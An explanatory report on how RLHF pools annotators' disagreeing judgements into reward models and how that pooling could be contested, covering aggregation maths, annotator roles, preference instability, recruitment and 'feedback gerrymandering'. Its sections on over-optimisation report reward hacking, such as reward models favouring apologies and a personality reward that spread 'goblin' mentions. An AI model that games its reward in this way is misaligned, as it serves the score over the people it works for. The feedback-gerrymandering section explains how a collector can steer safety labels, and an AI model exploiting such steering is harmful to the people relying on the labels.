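# Contesting how human feedback is pooled into reward models

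## From individual judgements to a reward model, and what can be contested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people prefer. A company first has people, called annotators, judge a model's answers. Usually an annotator makes a comparison, choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. The company uses many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a number meant to predict how much people would prefer it. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

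Annotators often disagree, but each answer gets only one score. Some procedure must therefore combine their conflicting judgements into a single ranking, and that procedure is an aggregation rule even if nobody chose it deliberately. The trained model then influences many people who took no part in the comparisons.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of answers that split its annotators. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. The paper attributes the split to length. Some people want detail and others want brevity, so the annotators disagreed without any of them making a mistake.

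### Collecting comparisons

The necklace pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. An annotator could call a tie, or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators chose different answers, and excluded those where everyone's preference was slight. The remaining pairs made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with three to five annotators per pair. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained a model on that release did so without them.

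Companies usually buy comparisons from specialised vendors. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a smaller contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Before work starts, the buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions that set priorities and settle awkward cases, so an annotator's choice already reflects some of the company's views about what "better" means. The choice is also relative, so one of the two necklace answers would win even if both were poor.

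Annotators often mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Some early projects used eight points, an even number that rules out ties. Developers then commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training the reward model, so an annotator who found one answer barely better counts as much as one who found it far better.

### Fitting the reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices:

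P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here y and y′ are two answers to the same prompt, and r(y) is the score of answer y. P is the probability that an annotator drawn at random prefers y to y′. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1.10 points gives 0.75. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score does not change any prediction.

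To find the scores, developers minimise a quantity called the logistic loss. Each comparison contributes

log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected. The contribution is small when the chosen answer has a much higher score and large when the scores point the wrong way. Developers add up the contributions and adjust the reward model until the total is as low as they can get it.

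Suppose three of the four annotators preferred the long necklace answer. If both answers have the same score, each comparison contributes 0.69 and the total is 2.77. If the long answer leads by 1.10, each of the three majority choices contributes 0.29 and the dissenting choice contributes 1.39, for a total of 2.25. A lead of 2 raises the total to 2.51, because the dissenting choice now contributes 2.13. The total is lowest at a lead of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), where the formula predicts that three people in four prefer the long answer.

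The dissenting vote therefore holds the lead down only if it reaches the training data, and often it does not. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard practice is to take a majority vote and train only on the winning label. The necklace pair then supplies one label in favour of the long answer, and its loss keeps falling as the lead grows, from 0.69 at no lead to 0.29 at a lead of 1.10 and 0.13 at a lead of 2. Only other comparisons and the limits of the reward model then keep the lead from growing.

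Keeping every vote helps less than the calculation suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with and without pooling the votes, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Both kinds of model scored the two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. One model, trained on pooled HelpSteer2 ratings, put the two answers 1.57 points apart on average where annotators agreed, and 1.34 apart where they strongly favoured opposite answers. This is probably because a reward model estimates scores from features that many answers share, rather than storing a separate score for each answer, so a few votes on one pair have little influence on its estimates.

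This generalisation makes a reward model useful, since nobody can compare every possible answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the scores must carry over from the answers people judged to new answers, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the annotators to a much larger population. They also report that, in an idealised case with unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers as the Borda voting rule would. An answer's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to another answer drawn at random from the candidates.

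### Training the language model

The reward model then guides the training of the language model. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, developers look for the model π that maximises, on average over prompts x,

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The symbol π stands for the language model in training, seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers y that it gives to prompt x. π_base is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from the starting one: it is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they part. The number β sets the exchange rate between score and drift. A large β makes drift cheap and training aggressive. (Many other texts write β where this formula has 1/β, which reverses its meaning.)

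The penalty keeps the model being trained near its starting point, so that it mostly produces answers like those that annotators saw. The reward model is most reliable on such answers.

If training reaches the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y))

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. In the necklace question, the long answer's score is 1.10 higher. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, then at β = 1 the odds become 3 to 1, and the trained model gives the long answer 75% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who preferred it. At β = 3 the odds are 27 to 1, or 96%, and at β = 5 they are 243 to 1, or 99.6%. The annotators' votes are the same in all three cases, so how often the model gives the minority's preferred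 answer depends on β, which the developer sets.

### Why small errors in the scores grow

The same exponential factor magnifies mistakes. Suppose people are evenly divided over two answers, but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 points higher. This is a minor prediction error, because the reward model predicts that 55% of people prefer that answer when 50% do. The trained model favours that answer 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20.

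Not every error has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 paper on how training exploits faulty scores, considers a reward model that overrates every answer by the same constant. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so training against it does no harm. Errors do harm when they are tied to some feature that the language model can produce more of. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which a language model can easily produce more often.

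OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents such a case in a commercial product. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward meant to encourage playful language. When staff later compared answers to the same problems, they found that in 76.2% of the datasets this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. The company says one way such a habit can spread is through the reuse of model-written answers in later training data. It does not disclose whether the reward was based on human comparisons or an automatic grader, so the case is evidence of how a scoring bias grows, but not of where this one began.

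Researchers call the general pattern over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount, true quality at first rose with the square root of the drift from the starting model, and past a certain point it stopped rising or declined. Aouad and colleagues asked how that point depends on the number of comparisons. Their answer is that the attainable gain grows roughly as

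√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted drift. The reasoning behind log M is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they carry no information about any others. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n answers beats the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of log n. No method of reading the comparisons can get past that ceiling. Drift beyond about log M therefore buys nothing and risks harm.

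The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. The largest dataset in the experiments held 300,000 comparisons, and ten times as many would raise the ceiling by only about 9%. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback also helps, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the gains shrink with each round.

The formula fitted the experiments closely, but a single large reward model stood in for the annotators, so there was one true ranking to recover. The results therefore describe errors caused by too little data. They cannot show what happens when the scores misrepresent people who want different things, which more comparisons would not fix.

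### Reward models beside other training signals in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers write a list of explicit criteria, called a rubric. An AI judge assesses an answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one number.

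Some developers do not use a reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning had an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers could avoid using a reward model, whose noise might have obscured the training signal. No such check exists for the necklace question, or for most questions about tone, tact or politics.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, combines several sources of feedback. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes later-stage training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Claude uses that document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The same system card also mentions workers, engaged through outside platforms, who help with "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026)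 for another model, Claude Opus 5, likewise lists preference data used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is less specific, listing changes to grading during reinforcement learning among its alignment improvements.

How much weight human comparisons carry in the newest models is not public, and Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data is unknown. Replacing human data with AI data does not remove the problem of pooling, because somebody still decides which criteria enter a rubric and how much each one counts. Similarly, whoever writes a constitution has to settle conflicts between principles on which people differ, whether or not the public helps write it.

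### What contestability means

In everyday terms, to contest a decision is to dispute it before someone who can change it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes contestability as the ability to contest, appeal or challenge algorithmic decisions. It examines 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Some submissions treated contestability as a principle in its own right, others as a means to fairness or accountability. The government had proposed letting people challenge the use or output of an algorithm. Many respondents also wanted people to be able to challenge its design, training data, decision rules and effects on whole groups, but several warned that individuals would struggle to contest these because they cannot see them.

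Broadly defined, a system is contestable if people can intervene at every stage, from design to daily use. Almada, whose proposal Lyons and colleagues discuss, would have a representative sample of those concerned take part in the design, so that many objections come up before the system decides anything.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, defend a much narrower account. They take contestability to mean giving people information they can use to demand that a decision about them be revoked, which includes having it reviewed, corrected or made again. They have in mind a layperson, such as a rejected job applicant, facing one unfavourable and fully automated decision. They treat whether anyone should use the system at all as a separate question, which they call justification. They separate the two for practical reasons. Experts can justify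 a system by its overall record, and its developers bear the burden of proof. A person contesting a decision has to find the error in their own case, often against an institution with reasons to hide it. Huang and Grote therefore require only evidence that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review but not necessarily to win one.

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, distinguish three things a person can contest: a system's output, the reasoning behind it, and the whole model. Their example is a lender whose program grants loans only to people in continuous employment. A rejected applicant can contest the output by arguing that this refusal was wrong, or contest the reasoning by objecting that the program treated parental leave as a gap in employment. Someone else, perhaps a regulator, can contest the whole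 model by arguing that continuous employment is a bad test for everybody. An applicant can challenge the output without an explanation from the lender, though having one strengthens the case, but challenging the reasoning or the model requires an explanation. Leofante and colleagues add that a system is contestable only if a successful challenge leads to redress, meaning a change that fixes the fault.

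Reward models fit the narrow account badly. When a chatbot gives a long answer about necklaces, it has made no decision about the user that anyone could revoke, and the user can ask for a shorter one. The reward model has already made long answers more likely across millions of conversations. Most serious objections to it concern the whole model, and Huang and Grote would treat these as questions of justification. Their emphasis on usable information and an actual review is still worth keeping, because openness in principle does little for someone who cannot find out what to object to. For reward models, then, contestability is best understood as the degree to which affected people can challenge a decision, rule or score and get a review that can change it. Affected people are those whose lives or treatment the trained model influences, whether or not they use it or gave feedback.

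The goblin case shows that people can notice a symptom without being able to trace its cause. Users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI found the cause by comparing the rewards given to answers with and without the creature words, a test that nobody outside the company could have run. Removing the faulty reward did not correct models that had already learned from it, so GPT-5.5, which was already in training, kept the habit.

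### Four things a person might contest

The path from the annotators' choices to the trained model offers four targets for a challenge. The necklace case gives an objection to each.

| What a person contests | A possible objection | What the person would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| What the judgements mean | Annotators chose the long answer as the more thorough reply to this question, and the company read the choice as a general taste for length | The instructions and rating scale that annotators worked with |
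| Who was asked | People paid to read answers closely may tolerate length better than people reading on a phone | How the company recruited annotators, and from which groups |
| The aggregation rule | A three-to-one split became a single vote for the long answer | The individual judgements, and the procedure that combined them |
| The scores | The reward model favours length even where it adds nothing | Scores for answers that differ only in length |

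The strength of training, β, belongs with the scores, since it determines how much a given lead in score matters.

A challenge to one of these can succeed even if the others are sound. A company could recruit a perfectly representative group of annotators and still discard the judgements of a large minority by taking a majority vote. It could also count every vote but misinterpret what the votes meant. Depending on the challenge, the remedy could be new instructions, new annotators, a new calculation on the old data, or a repaired reward model.

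Little of the information called for in the right-hand column is public. The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the official form. It reports that the company draws on users' interactions with its products, synthetic data and material created by its vendors, including work by experienced professionals. It does not mention comparisons between answers, and the form has no heading for how a developer combines people's judgements. A reader could not tell from the summary whether a question like the one about the necklace ever went to four annotators, one annotator or another AI model.

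## What an annotator's judgement is taken to mean

Suppose again that three of the four annotators choose the long answer about necklaces. How the company should use their votes depends on whether it hired them to apply its own taste, to find out what users like, or to decide the matter on users' behalf. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these roles extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind.

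### Extension, evidence and authority

On the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every answer. An annotator should pick whichever answer the designers would pick, and the designers have no reason to keep a choice they disagree with. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

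On the evidence model, annotators tell designers something the designers did not know, either a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or a community's view, such as whether a song lyric is offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are making a mistake. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work under this model because the company let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by how much they agreed.

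Under the authority model, a choice counts because of who made it. Coyne likens the annotators to a "mini-legislature", whose decision gives the company a reason to act even if the company thinks it is wrong. A lone annotator does not have this authority, and a group has it only if it is random or representative and the company in some way consents to follow it.

Coyne draws out what each model implies for the work itself:

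| Model | Choosing annotators | Wording the question | Checking quality | Combining answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Agreement with the designers' own labels, or among annotators | A single yes-or-no label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Is this true, given what you know? | Agreement among annotators | A single label is usually enough |
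| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Agreement is a poor test, since communities are divided | The share of people on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Agreement is a poor test, since representatives may differ | A question of fairness, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

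The models also differ in which complaints count. If annotators only extend the designers' views, critics can't object merely because the company overruled the majority. The company could side with the one annotator who wanted a short answer about necklaces. A critic could still show that annotators had misread the instructions, or argue that the company's taste is bad, but the second complaint is about the company's policy rather than the vote.

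If annotators' judgements are treated as evidence about facts, a critic can object that the annotators lacked expertise, or that the designers ignored those who had it. If the judgements are treated as evidence about a community, the critic can object that the sample left people out, or that the company recorded a 60–40 split as a yes. Under the authority model, a critic has a serious complaint if the designers overrule the majority or dismiss annotators for dissenting. A minority that loses every vote also has a grievance. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose on one question have a chance of winning on others.

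Some of the models can sensibly be combined. A jury, for example, has authority partly because its members are drawn at random from the public and partly because it tends to reach the truth. Authority and extension can't be combined, because a company that selects annotators for agreeing with it removes the independence that gives them authority. Unclear instructions can mix the models by accident. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and each had to guess whether that meant by OpenAI's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne is most concerned about companies that present annotators as independent while keeping the power to overrule them. The company then seems less responsible for harm, and people may take complaints to the wrong place.

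Coyne would use different models for different questions. The company may set a chatbot's tone, since that is largely a matter of product design. Experts should check medical doses, and a representative sample should judge what is offensive. Coyne would use the authority model to settle whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Who won is a factual question, but refusing to answer it is a political choice. Someone must still decide how much each set of judgements counts when they conflict. Coyne replies that a single reward model already contains such a weighting, and that the three models apply to the weighting as well. That is correct, but people can still dispute which model should govern the weighting. Authority is also not always better for the people affected, because the extension model makes the company clearly responsible for the result.

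### Whether there is a preference to measure

All three models assume that an annotator's answer expresses a judgement of some kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that it often does not. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people asked the same question months apart gave close to random answers. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind. These preferences carry some information about a person's values, but a change of wording can reverse them.

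Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether responses are valid before asking how to aggregate them. Their first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone scored identical answers to identical prompts at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive.

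These cases show that such instability exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. They also decided for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a given answer. Their finding that every inconsistent rating of a greeting was a non-attitude therefore follows partly from their own coding rule. People also gave the ratings during conversations, so the same words may have appeared in different circumstances.

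In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test whether wording affects ratings. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of people's paired ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

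Their broader estimates are less secure. They report that 36% of paired ratings in PluriHarms were inconsistent, meaning at least 15 points apart. But this figure includes four pairs of prompts whose differences should change the rating, such as a mild and a graphic account of cruelty to a cat. On those pairs, 27% of the paired ratings moved by more than 15 points in the expected direction. They count these as correct in the appendix but as inconsistent in the 36% figure. For PRISM, they report a rate of 20% of 683 pairs in the main text and 55% of 43,933 pairs in an appendix, at the same similarity threshold.

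Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. They then simulated panels of five annotators that labelled each prompt harmful or not by majority vote. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different label from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7.3%). The reported 18.6% is close only to the sum of the two, 28 prompts, so about 11% is the safer figure for the effect of filtering. Even that would probably be lower on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose mostly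 borderline prompts for PluriHarms.

The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive. The measure may produce some of this pattern. A person who rates everything about self-harm near 100 will have a small spread and a high average, while one who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones will have a larger spread and a lower average. Filtering out people with a large spread could therefore remove careful annotators along with careless ones. The company is entitled to do this under the extension model if the result suits it, but under the authority model it would be removing voters by a test that correlates with how they vote.

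Both datasets consist of ratings, but most reward models learn from comparisons. A rating can drift from 87 to 54 without changing which of two answers a person prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that training on a weak preference can be reasonable, for instance when someone picks the same answer in 75% of contexts.

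Their argument need not conflict with research that treats disagreement as meaningful. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of the disputed cases in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues compared different people, while Ghafouri and colleagues compared people with themselves. If each annotator judges a pair only once, nobody can tell a firm minority view from a passing one. Repeating some items would help, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. Repetition would not reveal whether annotators consistently take "helpful" to mean different things, such as informative or comforting; that requires interviews or comparisons between groups.

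### Better, or merely acceptable

A person with a stable preference may still find both answers acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 participants in Malaysia and 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three people judged three candidate answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. A procedure that keeps a single winner would discard the others. Chua and colleagues give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would say 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

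The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won majority approval on about 80% of prompts. The figure therefore shows that people were willing to accept several answers, but not that they agreed on which ones. When all three people had to accept an answer, 21.5% of prompts had more than one such answer, against about 18% by chance. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of real alternatives. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, the winning answer gave practical advice, and two of the three participants also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

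Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A reward model trained on every vote would not simply discard the less popular of two acceptable answers. But because annotators only compared answers with each other, their votes don't show whether a losing answer was unacceptable or was good and narrowly lost. If a company treated the losing answer as a mistake, an affected person could fairly object. To answer the objection, the company would need to have asked annotators separately whether each answer was acceptable.

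### Choosing between principles

Annotators also have to interpret their instructions. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare the freedom this gives them to a judge's discretion. They examined two public datasets of safety comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of answers, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which answer each principle favoured, if either. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs, and in those cases the annotator's choice shows which principle took priority. In HH-RLHF, annotators tended to put avoiding racism and sexism above being helpful, but no principle took priority every time.

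On other pairs, every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one. Annotators still chose the opposite answer in 28.9% of these cases in HH-RLHF and in 14–20% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because the principles came from a different project and GPT-4o determined which answer each one favoured. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but only because the consensus was based on its own judgements. Annotators asked to apply these principles would have been wrong to depart from them, but Anthropic had let its annotators decide what "harmless" meant, so their departures were not mistakes.

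Buyl and colleagues then tested whether models trained on these choices ranked the principles as people did. On HH-RLHF, two reward models that they trained put 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the human ranking. The language models trained with those reward models did so for 71% and 44% of pairs, no closer to the human ranking than before training (69% and 39%). The researchers asked the language models to choose between answers, which may not reflect how the models reply to users. Even so, a successful challenge to how annotators weigh principles could change the reward model but have little effect on the chatbot.

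### Whether noise averages out

A common reply to these worries is that errors cancel when a company collects enough judgements. This is largely right for random errors, which push in no particular direction. If individual ratings are typically 20 points from the true average, the mean of five ratings is typically off by about 9 points and the mean of 100 by about 2.

In comparisons, however, random choices pull the vote toward an even split. Suppose 75% of people with a view prefer the long necklace answer, but 40% of annotators have no view and choose at random. The long answer then gets about 65% of the votes, no matter how many annotators the company hires. It still wins, but its lead in score falls from 1.10 to 0.62. The reward model will therefore underestimate how strongly people feel about subjects on which annotators choose at random more often.

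Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate considerable randomness in their labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with half their labels random scored 0.757 and 0.629 on two benchmarks where guessing scores 0.5. A systematic shift in how annotators used the rating scale had almost no effect. Such a shift can be harmless if it leaves the order of the answers unchanged, as a constant error in the scores does. It matters more when a program has to predict the ratings themselves. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports that such a program performed better with random scatter in the ratings than with ratings that were consistently too high or too low.

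Averaging over more people does not remove an error that consistently favours one kind of answer. Two pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent show how this differs from an error that averages out. One pair asked in two ways how to find weaknesses in an app. About 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost the same, at 48 and 49. In the second pair, about a reactor, a similar share (24%) gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were 80 and 65. If the two reactor prompts really are equivalent, the wording alone moved the average by 15 points, and asking more people would only measure that gap more precisely.

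Working conditions might cause similar shifts. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that prolonged stress or distressing material could change what annotators reward, but they have not measured the effect. If annotators share the same conditions, their errors may also be correlated, in which case each extra annotator adds less information. If individual errors are typically 20 points and have a correlation of 0.1, the average would typically be about 6 points off even with unlimited annotators. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, because such a bias can make annotators agree more. To detect it, a company would have to give the same pairs to people working under different conditions.

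## Who is asked, and how the result can be steered

Before a company combines judgements, it has to find annotators, decide which applicants to keep, and choose which answers each annotator will judge. These decisions can change the reward model even if every annotator is careful and honest.

### Recruitment and screening

The fullest public records of how annotators were recruited are several years old. In 2019 OpenAI bought judgements from Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers described the task with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. The paper warns against using the same annotators to train a model and to evaluate it. A good result would show that the model had learned what those annotators reward, but not whether they reward the right things.

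In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how applicants were screened. They flagged sensitive content and compared answers, and the researchers checked how often the results matched their own labels, with a target of 75%. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a target of 6. The researchers applied both cut-offs loosely and made the final choice by judgement.

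Developers often call their own reference answers gold labels. Suppose a screening test has 40 pairs of answers, and on 12 of them the gold label favours the longer answer only because of its length. An applicant who agrees with the developer about everything except length gets 28 out of 40, or 70%, and fails. The annotators who pass will mostly favour the long necklace answer, and the votes will include none from the people the test removed. This matters if the developer presents its annotators as a sample of the public.

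Anthropic recruited differently in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what developers disclose, reports that the company hired mainly experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept the most prolific. Anthropic did not filter them for agreement, but Coyne notes that it still chose people, mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Anthropic's annotators all lived in the United States, while 53% of OpenAI's lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Most people in both groups had a degree.

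Such details have since become rare. Chalkidis examined the documents for six families of models and found little or nothing about annotators after 2023. OpenAI, for example, gave no information on hiring annotators for GPT-4 or its successors. A recent exception is *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models built by a consortium. Consortium members judged answers alongside outside annotators, who were recruited through a competitive tender and tested on sample tasks. *PLLuM* describes this recruitment and training as the foundation for high agreement among annotators. But a selection test can itself produce agreement, so high agreement among those who passed is weak evidence that other Polish speakers would agree.

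A company can also remove annotators later, for example for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in annotators' consistency. Dropping the less consistent half of their annotators would therefore probably change the demographic mix very little, but it would raise the average harm rating. A table of annotators' ages, genders and nationalities would not reveal the change.

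### Steering honest answers through assignment

Once the company has its annotators, somebody has to decide who judges what. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) call whoever does this the collector. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, named after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, they show that the collector's choices can steer a model even if everyone answers truthfully.

Their example has two annotators, Alice and Bob, who can each judge one response, and two responses, one about health and one about politics. Past judgements suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call health responses unsafe, and that Bob is more likely than Alice to call political ones unsafe. The collector first assigns Alice the political response and Bob the health response, then swaps them. Each person still judges one response, and if they belong to the same demographic group, every quota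 still holds. But both responses are now more likely to be labelled unsafe. If each annotator calls 80% of responses on their sensitive subject unsafe and 20% on the other, the swap raises the expected share of unsafe labels from 20% to 80%.

The full procedure works as follows:

1. The collector reads people's past judgements and the content of the new items, but not the new judgements, which do not exist yet.
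2. For each person and item, the collector predicts a judgement. The prediction starts from how people in general would judge such content, and then adds an adjustment for how this person has differed from the average on similar items.
3. The collector picks the assignment with the highest total of predicted judgements (or the lowest, to push the model the other way). The assignment must keep each person's workload, the number of people per item and any demographic quotas unchanged.
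4. The chosen people give their real judgements. The average for each item becomes the target for training.
5. A model learns to predict these averages from the content alone, without knowing who judged what.

In step 3 the collector maximises

Σ m(i, p) · ŷ(i, p)

where m(i, p) is 1 if person i judges item p and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(i, p) is the predicted judgement. Suppose one person is stricter than average by the same amount on every subject. Since that person's workload is fixed, the extra strictness adds the same total to every assignment and gives the collector nothing to exploit. Steering works only through people whose strictness varies by subject, as Alice's and Bob's does.

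Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on DICES, a dataset in which people judged whether chatbot responses were safe. Because each person had already judged many responses, the researchers could simulate data collection by revealing only the judgements that an assignment called for. Three people judged each training response. The researchers compared the steered model with models trained on six neutral assignments, which met the same quotas but did not take people's judgements into account.

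| Data | People | New judgements per person | Rise in responses flagged "unsafe" (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 responses, split S1 | 104 | 3 | 63.1 | 48.5 to 76.6 |
| 350 responses, split S2 | 104 | 3 | 5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| 990 responses, smaller training set | 144 | 3 | 8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 990 responses, larger training set | 144 | 9 | 6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

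All four estimates are in the intended direction, but only those for S1 and the smaller training set are firm evidence. For S2, another standard way of calculating the interval gives −1.4 to 11.5, which includes zero. For the larger training set, the sign depends on which neutral assignments the steered model is compared with. Against the researchers' first two, the share of responses it flagged was 5.5 points lower, and nearly all of the change from −5.5 to +6.1 came from using different neutral assignments.

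S1 and S2 use the same people and the same 350 responses, divided differently into past, training and test items. The steered judgements were fairly similar, with 44% "unsafe" in S1 and 38% in S2, yet the resulting models flagged 72% and 5% of test responses. A model flags a response when it estimates a more than 50% chance of an "unsafe" judgement, so a modest change in the training data can probably move many responses across that threshold at once. A company that never tried to steer could, by chance, have ended up with either of the first two neutral assignments in S1. One produced models that flagged nothing, and the other produced models that flagged 31% of responses.

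The steered S1 model was also obviously less accurate, flagging 66% of the responses that the reference judgements treated as safe. A collector's power to steer the model comes from access to detailed histories of individual annotators. When the researchers linked only 10 of each person's 100 past judgements to that person and left the other 90 anonymous, the share of responses the model flagged fell by 49 points.

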